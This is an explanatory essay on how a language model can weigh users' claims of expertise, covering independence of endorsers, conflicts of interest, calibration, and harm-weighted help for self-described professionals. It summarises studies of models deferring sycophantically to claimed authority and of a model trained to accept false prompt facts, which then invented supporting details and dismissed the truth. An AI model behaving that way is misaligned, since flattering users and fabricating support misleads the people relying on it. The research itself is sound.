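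Questions can also hurt honest users. If 9 pretenders pass, 46 people answer badly, and 10 of them are real engineers. A model that treated all 46 as pretenders would be wrong about more than one in five. Some of the 10 may be tired, in a hurry or writing in a second language. Typing to a chatbot is also different from talking to colleagues on a building site, which matters even if people who can do a job can also talk about it, as Collins and Evans believe. Users can resent questions too. Cao and Huang found that questions that were too advanced tended to frustrate people, who tolerated simpler ones better.

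A model can reduce these drawbacks by asking only when a mistake would be serious, and by choosing questions whose answers it needs anyway. For example, "What do the joists above the wall rest on?" is useful whether or not the user is an expert, and asking it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. An engineer who has inspected the house can answer in one line, but anyone else would have to lift a floorboard to answer truthfully.

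## Agreement among experts and conflicts of interest

If questioning one engineer doesn't settle whether a wall carries load, a homeowner can ask others. Suppose the homeowner tells the model that three engineers have looked at the wall and all say it carries no load. How much their agreement strengthens the evidence depends on how the three reached their opinions and what each stands to gain.

### The guru and the followers

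Goldman argues that the number of people who agree with a claim proves little by itself. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once someone has heard the guru make a claim, hearing a thousand followers repeat it gives no further evidence that it is true. Likewise, a fourth person who repeats a rumour adds no evidence if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source.

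The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru, because they hold the same beliefs. The trouble is that they never disagree when the guru is wrong. Goldman therefore requires a second endorser to meet this condition:

P(second agrees | first agrees and the claim is true) > P(second agrees | first agrees and the claim is false)

Dividing the left side by the right gives the likelihood ratio for the second endorsement. For a blind follower both sides are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the belief doesn't change. The ratio is also 1 for someone who copies the guru only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

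Suppose each engineer is right about walls 70% of the time, and the model starts with a probability of 0.20 that this wall carries no load. The table shows how far different endorsements should move it:

| Who says the wall carries no load | Likelihood ratio | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| One engineer and two who copy the first | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| One engineer and a checker who catches half of the first one's mistakes | 4.7 | 0.54 |
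| Two independent engineers | 5.4 | 0.58 |
| Three independent engineers | 12.7 | 0.76 |

Suppose a second engineer checks the first engineer's conclusion, and always agrees when it is right but agrees only half the time when it is wrong. Agreement is then twice as likely if the conclusion is right (a ratio of 1/0.5, or 2). Experts can therefore read each other's work and still add evidence by agreeing with it, as long as they would sometimes object when it is wrong.

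A small group can also outweigh a large one. If one engineer and ten people repeating that engineer's opinion say the wall can be removed, while two independent engineers say it must stay, the model's belief that it can be removed should fall to 0.10. A model that treated all thirteen opinions as independent would put that belief above 0.99.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts reached their views independently until something counts against it. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have often learned from the same third person.

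### Coady's reply

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that dependent opinions can add evidence, and offers a qualified defence of counting how many people hold a view. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reasoning with a weather forecaster. People who repeat the forecast because they know the forecaster's record may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters. Their agreement is then evidence that the forecaster is reliable.

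The same argument applies to the earlier wall example, where 50 of the 95 people who said they were structural engineers really were, and one such person's opinion raised the belief from 0.20 to 0.35. Suppose a neighbour who knows nothing about walls but checks licences would repeat the opinion of every real engineer but only one in eight pretenders. If the neighbour repeats this speaker's opinion, the chance g that the speaker is genuine rises from 0.53 to 0.90, and the belief rises from 0.35 to 0.52.

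However, this neighbour meets Goldman's condition. Real engineers are right more often than pretenders, so someone who mostly follows real engineers is more likely to repeat a true opinion than a false one. Coady's example is therefore consistent with the inequality, but it refutes the stronger claim that people who accept an expert's opinion without checking it never add anything.

Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that hearing the neighbour repeat the engineer's opinion gives you evidence only if you didn't already know that the neighbour would approve of the engineer. The new evidence is that the engineer passed the neighbour's check.

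However many such followers there are, they can only establish that the speaker is a real engineer, which would raise the belief to 0.59 if engineers are right 85% of the time. A second verified engineer who inspected the wall independently would raise it to 0.89.

### Agreement without copying

Experts' opinions can be dependent even if the experts have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by how it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They will all give the same answer about any particular chicken, so their agreement is no better evidence than one person's opinion. On his account, an opinion adds no evidence if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you already had.

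When three engineers apply the same rule of thumb to the same floor plan, their agreement is little more evidence than one engineer's opinion. The same is true of three copies of one language model. Agreement among different models may be only slightly better evidence, since they learn from much of the same text, and Batra and colleagues found that models often shared the same errors after debating.

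### Counting origins instead of endorsers

A model could apply Goldman's condition in three steps:

1. Find the endorsers, and what each of them said.
2. Trace each opinion back to its origin, such as an inspection, an experiment or somebody else's report.
3. Count the origins, with some extra credit for people who checked another person's work or reliability.

The phrase "experts agree" doesn't name the experts, so a model can't check who endorsed the claim. The user may have consulted three engineers, read one article or made the agreement up. Suppose the model's belief in the claim starts at 0.20 and would rise to 0.76 if three independent engineers had endorsed it. If the model assigns a 0.3 probability to those endorsements being real, its belief should be 0.3 × 0.76 + 0.7 × 0.20, or 0.37, the same as if one engineer had really endorsed the claim.

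In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) measured how models respond to groups of unnamed endorsers. They put 900 yes/no questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment to four models: Grok-3 Mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The prompt stated that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The researchers chose that answer at random, so it was right about half the time, whichever group had supposedly given it.

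Experts moved the models most, and larger groups moved them further. The table shows how often the models gave the same wrong answer as a group of nine:

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other models. The figures include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, about 11% of the reading questions.

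In a second experiment, the models saw opposite answers from one person and another language model. They rarely changed their original answer. When they did, they moved towards a human expert 81 to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question. They moved towards a friend only 28 to 40% of the time, so they usually preferred the other language model to the friend.

It isn't clear that the models trusted the experts too much. The experts' answers were uninformative only across the whole experiment, and nothing in a prompt revealed that. If nine independent experts were each right 70% of the time, their agreement would give a likelihood ratio of about 2,000, enough to overturn almost any answer. The models resisted nine experts on most of the factual questions, so they gave the experts far less weight than that. But the prompts didn't indicate whether the nine had worked separately, so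 the experiment can't show whether models would take independence into account.

### Many pages, one source

A model with a search tool can find named sources, but it then has to trace them. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for text that closely matched an article from another outlet, and found a match for 18.9%. The true share of copies in the news is probably higher, because the sample was only about 28% of a larger collection and many matching articles would have been outside the sample.

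The researchers classified 150 of the matching pairs. Of these, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other licensed content and 8 reproduced a press release. Only one was an article that a website had taken from another outlet. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

Metales and colleagues then tested whether models count copies as confirmation. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of claims that each model accepted:

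| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The mistake was to accept far more claims after seeing two extra copies. Llama and phi4 did this even when the prompt explained that the reports shared one source. For the two Gemini models, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Accepting a claim was not in itself a mistake, since the models had no other information about these people and accepted true claims about as often.

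Gemini 2.5 Pro detected when the reports were identical, but it didn't count sources correctly either. When told in a note that three reports had one source, it should have given them about as much weight as a single report. Instead it rejected every claim, including the true ones, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning. It also accepted every claim when the three reports used different words, although rewording a report doesn't make it independent.

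In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated the number of sources from the number of times a claim appears. They gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things, one version from a government agency and the other from social media users. The models had to choose one version without writing out any reasoning.

Repeating the social media version under a second user's name moved the models towards it by an average of 34 percentage points. Repeating it under the same user's name moved them by 30 points, although no one new had endorsed it. Printing it once under both users' names moved them by only 6 points. These models responded mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. Telling them to judge the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original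 preferences.

One remedy is to remove the copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, grouped the articles that seemed to copy each other, and showed the model only one from each group. This reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% when the copies were exact and 14% when they were reworded. Phi4 also accepted slightly fewer true claims.

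Detecting copies is the weak point. When phi4 rewrote 200 articles, software that compared wording linked none of the rewrites to their originals. A second test, which checked for names and figures that were missing from the earlier article, caught 91% of these rewrites. But it caught only 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked the same source, because journalists usually add new details. Neither test can detect two outlets that agree on a false story and write it separately.

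If a model only counts groups of linked sources, missing even a small share of copies matters. If software links each of ten copies to its original 92% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one copy looks like a new source. Someone who wants a claim to look independently confirmed therefore gains by publishing more copies.

### Why a stake in the answer matters

A stake in the answer weakens testimony much as copying does, because the speaker may say the same thing whether or not it is true. Goldman points out that interests can distort even sincere opinions. His example is an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire, and whose future work depends on giving strong testimony now.

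He also cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. The reports reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when nonprofit organisations had paid for the research, and 5% of the time when drug companies had.

If both groups studied similar drugs and the nonprofit reports were all correct, 38 of every 100 drugs would deserve an unfavourable report, but company-funded researchers would give one to only 5. This means 33 of their 95 favourable reports would be wrong. A favourable company-funded report would therefore be right 65% of the time, hardly better than the 62% chance that any given drug deserved one. An unfavourable report from the same researchers would be very strong evidence, because it went against their funder's interest.

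The real difference may be partly innocent. Companies may pay for studies of their most promising drugs, or leave disappointing results unpublished without distorting the ones they publish. The public seems to make some allowance for funding anyway. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific studies less credible after learning that they were privately funded.

### When a whole field shares a bias

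Comparing two experts can expose a bias that only one of them has. A bias that everyone in the field shares is harder to detect, because colleagues will confirm the biased opinion and examiners will award credentials to people who hold it. Goldman describes two ways a whole field can become biased. It may exclude people with a different viewpoint and so overlook evidence they would have noticed. It may also exaggerate its findings to outsiders while competing with other fields for money.

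Suppose there is a 20% chance that all the local engineers learned a faulty rule under which every wall of this type carries no load. Otherwise, they judge independently and are each right 70% of the time. If three of them say that the wall can be removed safely, the model's estimate of the probability that this is true rises from 20% to only 35%. It would rise to 76% if there were no risk of a shared rule.

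If ten engineers all say so, the belief falls back to 0.22. Ten independent engineers with this accuracy would all be right only about 3% of the time, so their perfect agreement mostly suggests that they are following the rule. Perfect agreement is less suspicious on an easy question, where independent experts would nearly always be right.

Much of what a language model knows about a field comes from text that people in the field wrote, so it may have learned the same faulty rule.

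### Whether models notice motives

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models take a speaker's interests into account. In their first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue than yellow circles an image contained, and could revise their estimates after seeing another player's number. Both models changed their estimates less when the other player had offered the number as advice than when the models had secretly seen that player's real answer. Both also changed their estimates less when the players were competing.

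The second experiment used short invented scenarios about finance, property and medicine. In each one, 16 speakers recommended an option, and the speakers differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to gain. The researchers compared the models' opinions of the option with a formula for what a speaker wants:

speaker's goal = λ × listener's benefit + (1 − λ) × speaker's own benefit

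The parameter λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). A careful listener gives less weight to a recommendation when λ is low and the speaker has much to gain from it.

The models had separately rated each speaker's benevolence and benefit, so the researchers could check whether the models' opinions followed from those ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91 for four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was lower, between 0.33 and 0.72, for three models that reason in writing before answering. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself but −0.14 when it was advising a user, which is a chatbot's usual role.

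The third experiment used 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. For the three models, the correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. Even then, the models did worse on long messages than on short ones.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models can account for motives in simple cases but often don't when there is more to read. This is plausible, but the fall in the correlations may exaggerate the failure. Every channel had a sponsor, so the speakers' incentives probably varied less than in the invented scenarios, which would weaken the correlations even if the models took incentives into account. The models may also have based their judgments on what the messages revealed about the products, which the formula ignores. All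 the models are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Hidden interests and honest ones

The invented scenarios gave the models information about what each speaker stood to gain. A user asking about a wall can leave that information out. A contractor who wants to finish by Friday can claim to be the homeowner or an engineer with no connection to the job. The businesses behind the fake experts in the British press also hid their interests. So when a speaker mentions no interest, that is only weak evidence that they have none.

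Genuine experts can have conflicts of interest too. Suppose a licensed structural engineer who also sells and installs steel beams is asked whether a wall carries a load. The engineer earns more if it does, so advice to install a beam deserves some caution, and the engineer deserves more trust than usual when saying that no beam is needed. The advice to install a beam may well be correct, though, and dismissing it because of the engineer's interest could lead to the ceiling collapsing.

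A model should therefore check whether the speaker has an interest and which answer would benefit them. It could ask the user who will do the work and who paid for the inspection. A dishonest user can lie, but an honest one may mention something that hadn't seemed important, such as that the contractor recommended and paid all three engineers. Even if the engineers inspected the wall separately, their agreement is worth much less than 0.76 if each wants more work from that contractor.

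## Checking the claim against what the model already knows

Besides considering a speaker's credentials, record and motives, a model can compare what the speaker says with what it already knows. If a self-described engineer writes that timber-framed walls never hold anything up, a model that has learned how timber houses are supported can tell that this is false, even if the engineer is licensed.

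### Direct and indirect calibration

This is Kitcher's direct calibration, the method that Goldman says novices can't use. In 1993, Kitcher also described indirect calibration, in which a scientist relies on the opinions of people whose authority the scientist has already judged directly. That doesn't help novices either, because it also starts from one's own opinions about the subject.

A model often has its own opinions about the subject a user claims to know. In the earlier example, g, the chance that a self-described structural engineer really is one, was 0.53. Suppose one such user makes five statements about building that the model can check. If engineers get such statements right 95% of the time and other people 60%, five correct statements raise g to 0.92, while four correct and one wrong lower it to 0.47.

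Those figures assume that the model is right about all five points. If it is wrong about one point in ten, a disagreement may be its own mistake, and four agreements and one disagreement then raise g to 0.64 instead of lowering it. A model that assumes its own opinions are correct will therefore underrate experts who know more than it does.

### What the model has read and what the engineer has seen

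The model may well know more settled facts than the claimant. Few engineers can recall as many textbooks and standards, and a pretender usually knows far less. The model loses this advantage on facts about a particular place, events after its training ended, and working habits that nobody writes down. For example, a local engineer may know that builders on one estate hid steel posts inside what look like light partitions, but this may not appear in any text the model learned from.

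Goldman compares the novice to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime and has no opinion of it to compare with theirs, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Even a model that knows plenty of engineering is in the same position with the house. It can ask when the user inspected the wall and whether they lifted any floorboards.

The model should therefore split the engineer's message into parts. It can check for itself whether floor joists normally rest on a wall that runs parallel to them, but for the direction of these joists it depends on the person who looked. It can then judge whether the conclusion follows from the two together.

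### Whether an expert's word replaces one's own reasons

Philosophers disagree about what listeners should do with their own reasons once an expert has spoken. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority, argues that an authority's word replaces the listener's own reasons. The listener still has them but no longer counts them, much as a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without considering whether hurrying is worth a fine.

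Raz argues that if you are wrong more often than an authority, you would do better to follow it every time than to give its opinion extra weight and sometimes overrule it. Whenever you overrule it, you make mistakes at your own higher rate. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time, while people choose green on about 75% of trials. If people's choices are unrelated to the flashes, they are right only 62.5% of the time.

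In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey rejects the view that an authority's word replaces all your other reasons, because you would then have nothing left with which to recognise an outrageous claim. Zagzebski replies that you would stop trusting a physician as an authority if they prescribed 4,000 pills an hour. But you could decide that only by comparing the prescription with what you already knew, and her theory rules out that kind of weighing. The theory also doesn't explain what to do when two authorities disagree.

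Lackey also answers the argument from accuracy. A listener could follow an expert every time because the expert's word outweighs the listener's other reasons, without discarding those reasons. And some policies do better than always deferring, such as following the expert except when the listener knows the expert is wrong.

An example with invented figures supports Lackey's policy, provided the listener can tell when they know something. Suppose an expert is right on 85 of 100 questions. A listener feels almost certain about 20 of them and is right on 99% of those, but on only 60% of the rest. If the expert is equally accurate on both kinds, a listener who always defers gets 85 right, and one who defers on all but the 20 gets about 88. But if the listener is right on only 80% of the questions that feel certain, not deferring on those lowers the score to 84.

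Lackey proposes treating an expert as an adviser rather than an authority, and weighing the expert's word alongside the other evidence, as jurors weigh expert testimony. An adviser must also be able to answer questions. Lackey describes a cancer specialist who tells a patient his diagnosis after hearing only the conclusion from a competent colleague. The specialist may know that the diagnosis is correct, but she can't explain it or respond to a challenge, so Lackey thinks she shouldn't simply assert it.

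Lackey suggests judging advisers partly by how clearly they explain things and how well they listen. These are good qualities, but a charlatan can also listen patiently. Treating experts as advisers suits a model mainly because it lets the model use what it already knows. The model may still defer almost completely on some points, such as when an engineer who has looked at the joists says which way they run, because it knows very little that it could weigh against the engineer's report.

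### The proposal to abandon the problem

Weighing an expert's word works only if the listener can weigh it well. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices can't do so in the cases where they most need to. His argument runs as follows:

1. Goldman wants his five sources of evidence to do more than describe how people choose experts. They should give novices grounds for trust, and so distinguish people who trust well from people who trust badly.
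2. In a lasting dispute, applying any of the five takes expertise. For example, scientists depend on one another all the time, and only someone who knows the field can tell whether their agreement reflects too much dependence.
3. An expert who settles a question in someone else's field by their own assessment is trespassing, and such judgments are unreliable. A novice who uses the five sources to settle a dispute does the same thing with less skill.
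4. Learning that a judgment came about in this way is therefore a reason to give it up.
5. What people really do with the five sources is extend trust they already have, for instance from a university to its graduates. This works if the original trust was well placed. If it wasn't, careful use of the sources spreads the mistake.

Levy concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the problem and instead help improve the conditions in which people trust. When trade spread among strangers, buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, so governments and trade associations created other ways to guarantee quality. Levy wants similar guarantees for information, so that signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability more closely.

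He accepts that people use the five sources and can gain knowledge from them. His main examples are public disputes, such as those over climate change and COVID lockdowns, in which both sides can produce people with impressive credentials. He says that disputes rarely last when outsiders can easily check the record. The question about the wall is more like the disputes that outsiders can check, because somebody can open the ceiling.

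The second and third steps are weaker when applied to a language model, because it has some of the field knowledge that novices lack. Levy also concedes that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than producing one. But his fifth step applies to models too. A model's knowledge comes from text that its developers chose and trusted, and astrologers would easily pass direct calibration by a model trained mainly on astrology textbooks.

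### When the model and an expert disagree

Suppose a model is right about 90% of yes/no questions of some kind, an expert is right about 85%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in two situations. The model is right and the expert wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.135. The expert is right and the model wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.85, or 0.085. Once they have disagreed, the model's confidence in its own answer should be:

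0.135 / (0.135 + 0.085) = 0.61

If there is only a 30% chance that the expert is genuine, and pretenders guess, the speaker's accuracy is 0.605 by the formula used earlier. The model's confidence then falls only to 0.85. The table gives the results for other starting points:

| Model's confidence before hearing the speaker | After a verified expert disagrees | After a speaker with a 30% chance of being genuine disagrees |
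|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The model should change its answer when its confidence falls below 0.5. In the third row, the model starts out 80% confident that the wall is load-bearing. An engineer who disagrees should make it less confident, but it should change its answer only if the engineer is verified.

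Models and engineers learn from some of the same books, so their mistakes are not always independent. If both were wrong on 5% of questions, instead of the 1.5% that chance would produce, the model that is right 90% of the time would be 94% confident in its answer when the engineer agreed, rather than 98%. When the engineer disagreed, it would be 67% confident rather than 61%.

### Sources that help a weak model and harm a strong one

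Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how models respond to a proposed answer. They ran more than ten million trials with twelve open models on problems in arithmetic, logic and science. The models either solved a problem alone, judged whether a proposed answer was correct, or solved the problem after a user or a tool had proposed an answer. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127.

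A slightly wrong answer could help or harm a model, depending on how often the model solved the problem alone. On arithmetic problems that a model almost never solved alone, such an answer raised its success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps by pointing it towards the right range. Success fell from 76% to 22% on problems that models usually solved alone, and from 100% to 41% on problems they always solved alone.

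Kawada and Kellis calculate how reliable a source must be before consulting it pays:

required reliability = (A − W) / (C − W)

A source improves a model's accuracy if it is right more often than (A − W)/(C − W), where A is the model's accuracy alone, C is its accuracy after seeing a correct answer and W is its accuracy after seeing a wrong one. If a model is right 20% of the time alone, 90% after a correct answer and 10% after a wrong one, any source that is right more than 12.5% of the time will help it. If another model's figures are 90%, 95% and 40%, the source must be right more than about 91% of the time. An engineer who is right 85% of the time would therefore raise the first model's accuracy and lower the second's.

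For all nine models that took the full arithmetic test, the required reliability was roughly zero or below on hard problems. On easier problems it rose to about 0.95 or more for eight of them and, in the paper's summary table, to 0.68 for the ninth. A source that is right half the time would therefore help each model with some problems and harm it with others, so no rule based only on the source is best.

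A simple rule can lose little accuracy, though. With a source that was right 80% of the time and problems of evenly spread difficulty, always consulting the source was at most 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the best rule, while never consulting it was 18 to 35 points less accurate.

A model that weighed answers correctly would never lose accuracy on average from being given someone else's answer, because it could keep its own whenever that was more likely to be right. These models lose accuracy because they defer too much when their own answer is already right.

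Asking a model to check a claim may not stop it from accepting a false one. In one set of logic puzzles, models adopted 93 to 100% of the invalid solutions they had rejected when judging them in isolation. Models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment likewise identified an impossible statistic when they saw it alone, but often still followed the analyst who reported it.

Models also accepted their own typical mistakes most readily. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers 6%. Some of this is reasonable, since an answer that already seemed likely needs less support from a source. But it means direct calibration won't expose a pretender who makes the same mistake as the model.

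### Yielding from uncertainty and yielding to the user

A model that gives up its answer may be trying to please the user, or may not have been sure in the first place. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate the two. They asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions 100 times each (50 for GPT-5.4) and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

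H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the answers that went to each option. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its answers equally between two. The researchers then suggested a new, wrong option and asked the model to choose between that and its first answer. The table shows how often the seven models switched, on average:

| Questions | Always gave the same answer (H = 0) | Answers varied (H > 0) |
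|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Llama-3.3-70B showed the largest difference, changing its answer on 7% of the economics questions it answered consistently and 77% of the others. GPT-5.4 changed its answer on 5.5% and 21.9%, respectively.

The suggestion came with one of three levels of authority. A neutral version asked the model to consider another option, an assertive one said the user believed that option was correct, and an authoritative one said an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had just reviewed the question and suggested it. Models generally switched more often as the authority increased. On the economics questions, added authority made Mistral and Qwen more likely to switch even when they had been consistent, while it affected GPT-5.4 mainly when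 the model had been uncertain.

Guo and colleagues go too far in calling it "pure sycophancy" when a model that has given the same answer every time (H = 0) switches. A model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, so consistency does not show that it has good reason to be certain. If it reconsiders after hearing from a panel of economists, it may be responding to evidence, even if it gives that evidence too much weight. Their finding that counting every switch as flattery exaggerates the amount of flattery is more secure.

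### False facts in the prompt

A claim presented with authority can override even very familiar knowledge. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave small models false statements about the colours of things and then asked for the colour. Qwen2.5-7B followed the false statement 90% of the time when the prompt presented it with high authority, as in "The grass is definitely purple", and 14% of the time when the prompt called it an unverified rumour. Changing the speaker's own stated confidence from "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" changed the rate by only about one percentage point.

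The researchers then swapped the part of the model's internal state that tracked authority between the two kinds of prompt. This reproduced 68% of the difference in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, so the authority signal helps cause the choice. But the prompts ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "The grass is", so a model might complete it to match the text without believing that grass is purple.

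In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a labelled part of the prompt, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. In one test, the original Qwen3-8B went along with the false fact in 30% of its answers, but it did so without citing the prompt as the source in only 8%. They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into the words it points towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often when the original model processed a false fact than when the prompt contained no fact.

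For this model, following a claim was usually different from believing it. As with Joswin and colleagues' probes, the evidence from inside the model is less direct than it looks, here because the original model was often processing text that another version had written.

The result changed when Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents that treated the fact in the prompt as true. After training on 10,000 facts, it acted on new false facts without citing the prompt 86% of the time on simple questions, up from 9%. In one example, it invented supporting details and dismissed the truth as outdated. But it still often conceded when a user challenged it. The models were small, and a more capable one might resist such training better.

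### When the model's confidence is wrong

The calculation for disagreements needs an accurate estimate of the model's own reliability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable. One may be able to tell which of its answers are doubtful and defer on those, while the other is equally sure of everything.

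*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. If such a model disagrees with a verified engineer who is right 85% of the time, it will calculate a 56% chance that its own answer is right and keep it. The chance is actually 40%, so it should change its answer. The models were most overconfident on hard questions, so they would tend to resist experts where they most needed help. They were underconfident on some easy questions, where they would tend to give up correct answers.

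More capable models can be overconfident too. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, it put its chance of success at 62% on average but solved 10%. Choosing problems that looked easy probably widened this gap, because it favoured those whose difficulty the model had underestimated. The estimates were still informative, since a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

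A more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, though two models did better than the human tester. Confidence may be least useful when a model judges the writer instead of the claim. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models judged writers' ages from their writing, and for five of them, stated confidence didn't help predict whether the answer was right.

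### True news that looks like an error

A true report of something that happened after a model's training data ends can contradict what the model has learned. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* reports that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." *Wired* described such errors as expected, given when the models' training data ended. But the error was avoidable, since Claude and Google's chatbot did not make it, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

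Outdated specialist knowledge is harder to notice. When ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open problems for Khaitan and colleagues, it included five that other people had already solved. If a mathematician had correctly said that one of these had a proof, a model relying on direct calibration would have counted the statement as a mistake.

When a user states a fact the model doesn't recognise, the model should consider whether its training text would have mentioned it. A model that knows a building standard well should doubt an unfamiliar change that supposedly happened 20 years ago, but it has no reason to doubt one from last month just because it doesn't recognise it. A pretender can therefore make up a rule and claim it is recent, so the model should look the rule up or say that it is relying on the user's word.

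## When a professional role is given as a reason to help

Some users mention a profession to be believed. Others mention one to get help that the model might not give a stranger. A self-described nurse who asks how much of a sedative a patient can safely have makes no claim about the drug. The model may already be able to give the correct limit, and has to decide whether to do so.

Whether a model should help someone who claims a professional role depends on the harm that would follow if the speaker is lying, not only on how likely the claim is to be true. A model can reasonably help when the claim is as likely to be false as true if a mistake would do little harm, and refuse when the claim is 95% likely to be true if a mistake could kill many people.

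A single message can raise the questions of whether the user has the role they claim and whether what they say is correct. Suppose a user who says they are a nurse states a maximum dose that is twice the real one and asks for a dosing schedule. Even if the model is sure that the user is a nurse, it should correct the maximum dose before helping with the schedule.

### Weighing the good against the harm

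Let g be the share of people sending the message who really are nurses. Let B be the average good that the answer does when the sender is a nurse, and H the average harm it does when the sender is not. Answering does more good than harm when:

g × B > (1 − g) × H

This is the same as requiring g to be greater than H/(B + H).

B and H measure only what the answer adds to what the sender could have found elsewhere. When the information is already public, H usually falls more than B. A busy nurse saves several minutes by asking a model, but someone determined to misuse the answer would willingly spend those minutes searching.

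Suppose the answer does each nurse one unit of good. Of the people who falsely say they are nurses, 1 in 20 would misuse the answer, and each misuse does 40 units of harm. The rest are students or worried relatives, and the answer makes no difference to them. The manufacturer publishes the limit in a leaflet, so the model's answer matters in only a quarter of the misuses. H, the average harm from answering someone who falsely claims to be a nurse, is then 1/20 × 40 × 1/4, or 0.5, and the model should answer if more than a third of the senders are nurses. If 80 out of 100 senders are nurses, answering does 80 units of good and 10 of harm.

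The table shows how the required share changes with the information:

| Information requested | H | Share of senders who must be nurses |
|---|---|---|
| A limit in a published leaflet | 0.5 | 33% |
| The same limit, if nobody had published it | 2 | 67% |
| Unpublished information that could do 100 times as much harm | 200 | 99.5% |

In the earlier example, 53% of self-described structural engineers were genuine. If the same share of self-described nurses were genuine, that would justify sharing the published limit but not the unpublished information.

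A stated role can change a model's decision only for requests between two extremes. For many questions, the role doesn't matter. The packet states how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and a model that told only nurses would make everyone else less safe. At the other extreme, a request is so dangerous that the model should help only if the user is 99.5% likely to be genuine, and nothing a user types could show that.

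Helping self-described nurses could also attract more pretenders. If 180 more pretenders joined the original 20, g, the share who are real nurses, would fall from 0.80 to 0.29. Answering would then do 80 units of good and 100 of harm.

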